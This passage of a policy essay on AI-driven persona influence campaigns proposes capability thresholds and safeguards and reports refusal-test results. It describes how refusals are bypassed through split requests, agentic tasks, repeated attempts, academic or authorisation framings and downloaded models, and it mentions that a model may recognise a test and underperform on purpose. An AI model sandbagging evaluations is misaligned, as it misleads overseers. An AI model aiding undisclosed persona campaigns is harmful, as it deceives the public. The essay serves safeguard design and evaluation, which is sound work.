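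| Level | Evidence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two of the three persona abilities | Refusal training, tested on long conversations about persona work; monitoring across accounts |
| 2 | Level 1 and the campaign score | The same, plus signals shared with platforms, and identity and purpose checks for customers who run many personas on live platforms |
| 3 | Level 2 and the human evidence | The same, plus outside testing of the safeguards before release, and no general access to tools for running personas on live platforms at scale |

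Each measure needs a margin for error, because tests can easily underestimate a model. Somebody may build a memory tool a month later that improves the model's score, or the model may recognise the test and deliberately underperform. With a threshold of 80% and a margin of five points, a campaign score counts as below the threshold only if its whole plausible range is under 75%. The threshold counts as reached if the whole range is at or above 80%, and any other result is inconclusive.

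| Invented campaign score | Plausible range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66–74% | Not reached |
| 72% | 67–77% | Inconclusive |
| 86% | 82–90% | Reached |

The default for an inconclusive result can depend on how much the safeguard burdens users. Refusal tests, monitoring and shared signals apply at once, as if the model had reached the level. Identity checks apply for 90 days. By then the developer must either have run a better test or publish its reasons for keeping the checks. Level 3 safeguards don't apply until there is human evidence. To prevent a developer from avoiding them by never doing the study, the outside testing becomes compulsory if the developer hasn't started one within those 90 days.

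Mythos 5.1 earned about 90% of the points in both of Anthropic's scenarios, which would be above the line. But that test isn't the core test, and Anthropic didn't publish separate scores for the three abilities or the human share of the work. Under this rule, the model would be rated inconclusive at Level 2. Anthropic would have to monitor accounts and share signals from the first day, and check the identity of large persona customers until it had a better test.

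### What refusal training achieves

Refusal training works very well on openly harmful requests. The fully trained versions of all four Claude models in the campaign test refused both scenarios. In a separate test of 300 harmful requests about elections, Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67%, or all but about one.

It works less well when the request is split into pieces or given as a task for an agent. The table gives Anthropic's results for two models, tested without the extra safeguards its products add.

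| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests in 16 policy areas, harmless responses | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| Single harmful requests about elections, harmless responses | 99.7% | 100% |
| Conversations about elections, appropriate throughout | 90% | 91% |
| Harmful tasks using a computer, refused | 85.7% | 93.8% |

The last row is the most relevant to running accounts. Its 112 tasks include distributing harmful content and abuse at scale, and Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse about one in seven. An operator can also try again after a refusal. If the model fails in one conversation in ten, and the failures are independent, five attempts have a 41% chance of producing at least one failure. Real failures probably cluster on certain kinds of request, so a determined operator who finds those kinds might succeed more often than this, and a careless one might succeed less often.

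A model can also give help while refusing a request. One simulated user kept reframing a request for a roster of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 declined each time, but in doing so described how to put one together. Evaluators should therefore grade the content of refusals instead of counting them.

Some of the protection comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to its own app. On single harmful requests, it raised the share of harmless responses from 94.7% to 99.5%. But an operator with a scaffold for fifty accounts would use the programming interface and write their own system prompt, so 94.7% is the figure to use for influence operations. In longer conversations about elections, the company's system prompt made no clear difference.

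Kowal and colleagues, whose work comes mostly from the research group FAR.AI, tested willingness differently. They asked models to persuade a simulated user of a statement and counted how often the models tried. The statements ranged from "cake is better than pie" to recruitment for terrorism. In August 2025, leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many agreed to persuade someone else to commit one.

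By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted almost none of the clearly harmful persuasion, while Gemini 3 Pro attempted nearly all of it, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deleting two sentences from the instructions, including the one that called the task research, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 75%. Letting it reason for longer lowered the rate from about 90% to about 25%. The other two models stayed near zero at every setting. The rate had also risen and fallen across successive Gemini Pro releases, with no overall trend.

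All three models are now old, so the results don't indicate which company's current model is safest. But they show that training can bring this behaviour close to zero, and that the behaviour can increase again in the next release. Developers should therefore repeat the test for every release and every reasoning setting.

For Marta, the more worrying result concerns milder topics. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories and for undermining human control only 15% to 20% of the time. A bypass is a milder topic still, and arguing against a road is legitimate, so a model that judges requests by topic has no reason to refuse. The harm comes from pretending that fifty independent residents are making the argument, which readers can't detect from any single message. A willingness test for persona work should therefore keep the topic harmless and vary the deception. For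 example, it could request the same fifty comments for a labelled simulation, for a campaign's own signed accounts, and for a live forum under invented names.

### Monitoring across accounts

Single messages can look innocent, so a developer has to look at many of them together. A customer asking for help with an annoyed comment about allotments is unremarkable. It is much easier to recognise a customer whose software writes as a hundred residents, decides which posts each of them should like, and answers accusations of being a bot. Anthropic found the 2025 network, which fits this description.

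The best evidence that monitoring works is the list of influence operations that developers have stopped, several before they had an audience. Anthropic reports that none of the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 used its Fable or Mythos models. This could mean that the safeguards on its strongest models deter operators, but it could equally mean that cheaper models were good enough or that operators who used the strongest ones escaped notice. We can't tell which explanation is right without an estimate of how many operations went undetected.

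A developer could get such an estimate by having an internal team or an outside tester run harmless simulated campaigns through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the monitoring staff. If the staff find 14 of 20, they catch roughly 70% of operations of that kind. The figure wouldn't cover cleverer operators, but it would be far more useful than a count of detected operations with no known total.

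Operators can weaken monitoring by dividing the work among several customer accounts or several companies' models, or by coming back later, as the "Stop News" operation did. Monitoring also reduces privacy, because a developer can connect messages only if it keeps them, and most of the people whose conversations it keeps are doing nothing wrong.

### Identity checks

Identity checks would limit certain uses to customers the developer has vetted. Companies already do this for other risks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for the version with looser safeguards, while everybody else gets the stricter one. These programmes show that a company can run such checks at a useful scale, but not that the checks would stop influence operations.

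An identity check would mainly stop people who use false names. The French advertising agency and the Istanbul company in Anthropic's cases were real businesses, and either could presumably have proved its identity. The developer therefore also needs to ask about purpose, such as which platforms the personas will appear on and whether people there will know they aren't real people. If the customer lies, the developer has clear grounds to close the account, and investigators have a name.

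The model can't verify a user's claim of authorisation from the conversation alone. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Reviewers also found that academic framings worked slightly better on it than on Mythos 5. If mentioning a university study is enough to change the model's response, the developer has to verify the study outside the chat.

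Checks also exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as activists under a repressive government, and they burden hobbyists more than companies with lawyers. The example rule therefore applies them only to customers who run many personas on live platforms.

### Sharing signals with platforms

The developer sees the instructions given to its model but often doesn't know which accounts publish the text, while the platform hosting those accounts doesn't know what wrote their posts. When the two combine their information, a suspicion about one persona can quickly lead to the rest of the operation's personas.

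Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. It also reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it helped found, announced plans in 2026 to share information beyond its members. Nobody has published how many accounts platforms remove because of such sharing, or how quickly, though platforms and developers could measure both. New posts still appeared on the Burke Institute's site after OpenAI exposed it, so publicity alone may not end an operation.

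The main harm is to people who are wrongly accused. A real retired nurse who uses a chatbot to tidy up her comments might share features with Marta. If a developer sends a platform only a verdict, the platform can't check it, and the nurse may lose her account with no explanation. Developers should therefore send the evidence behind each signal and leave the decision to the platform, which should also let people appeal.

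### What safeguards cost legitimate users

General figures on wrongful refusals are reassuring. Mythos 5.1 refused none of 300 harmless requests about elections. In Anthropic's test of sensitive but harmless requests, Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, refused none through the API and 0.34% in the company's app.

Even a 0.34% refusal rate could matter in a long relationship. If all 273 of a companion's messages were as sensitive as those test requests, the user would have a 61% chance of getting at least one refusal in 13 weeks. Most messages are much less sensitive, so the true chance is lower. But a single refusal in the voice of an AI assistant can spoil a character that took months to build, and tests that count refusals of isolated requests don't measure that damage.

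Those tests also contain few requests like those of a game designer, who may want fifty townspeople to quarrel about a road, lie to one another and hold grudges. Anthropic considers it a weakness that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing to voice an extremist when the request was framed as academic, and I agree for a model open to everyone. But some training needs unpleasant characters too. A course that teaches youth workers to talk with radicalised teenagers can't run its role-play exercise with a model that refuses to voice an extremist.

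Automatic filters could block more harmless work than refusal training does. In cybersecurity, Anthropic accepts that the filters on Fable 5.1 block some harmless work, because it wants a wide safety margin. A filter for persona campaigns with the same margin would probably block simulated patients, survey research and companion apps first, since they most resemble such campaigns. To check, an evaluator can collect a few hundred real projects of these kinds, run them with each safeguard on and off, and publish the share that fail alongside the share of simulated campaigns that the safeguard stops. A developer could then drop a safeguard that blocks as large a share of harmless projects as of campaigns.

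The clearest distinction between legitimate and harmful personas is still whether the people interacting with them know they are invented. Anthropic's refusal tests use a similar distinction, classifying networks of invented citizens for use on live platforms as harmful. A rule based on undisclosed use on live platforms would not affect most legitimate personas, but a developer can't always tell where the text will be used.

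### Models that anyone can download

Nearly all these safeguards depend on the developer controlling the operator's access to the model, so they fail once an operator has downloaded it, as with the agents that the *New York Times* attributed to Iran and China.

Operators can also choose among closed models. If two companies' models refuse and a third company's equally good model complies, the refusals mainly affect which company gets the business. Anthropic makes a related argument about its voluntary policy. It no longer promises to keep risk low regardless of what others do, because if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones could determine how fast the field moves. This is a strong argument against stopping model development alone, but a much weaker one against monitoring or refusal training, which cost little and don't let competitors get ahead.

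A threshold still gives platforms and election officials some warning, because downloadable models trail the best closed ones by some months. When a closed model reaches Level 2, they can estimate when anyone will be able to download a model that does too. The developer should tell them its verdict the day it reaches one, even if the verdict is inconclusive. Platforms and officials could use the months in between to test their detectors on posts from simulated campaigns and to decide how a town forum should confirm that its members are real.

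Developers of open-weight models face a harder choice, since they can't withdraw a model or add monitoring after release. The 90-day default in the example rule makes no sense for them, because nothing they learn on day 60 can change what people have already downloaded. They need to finish the tests before release, include a version retrained to remove refusals, and use a wider margin for error because scaffolds will keep improving for years.
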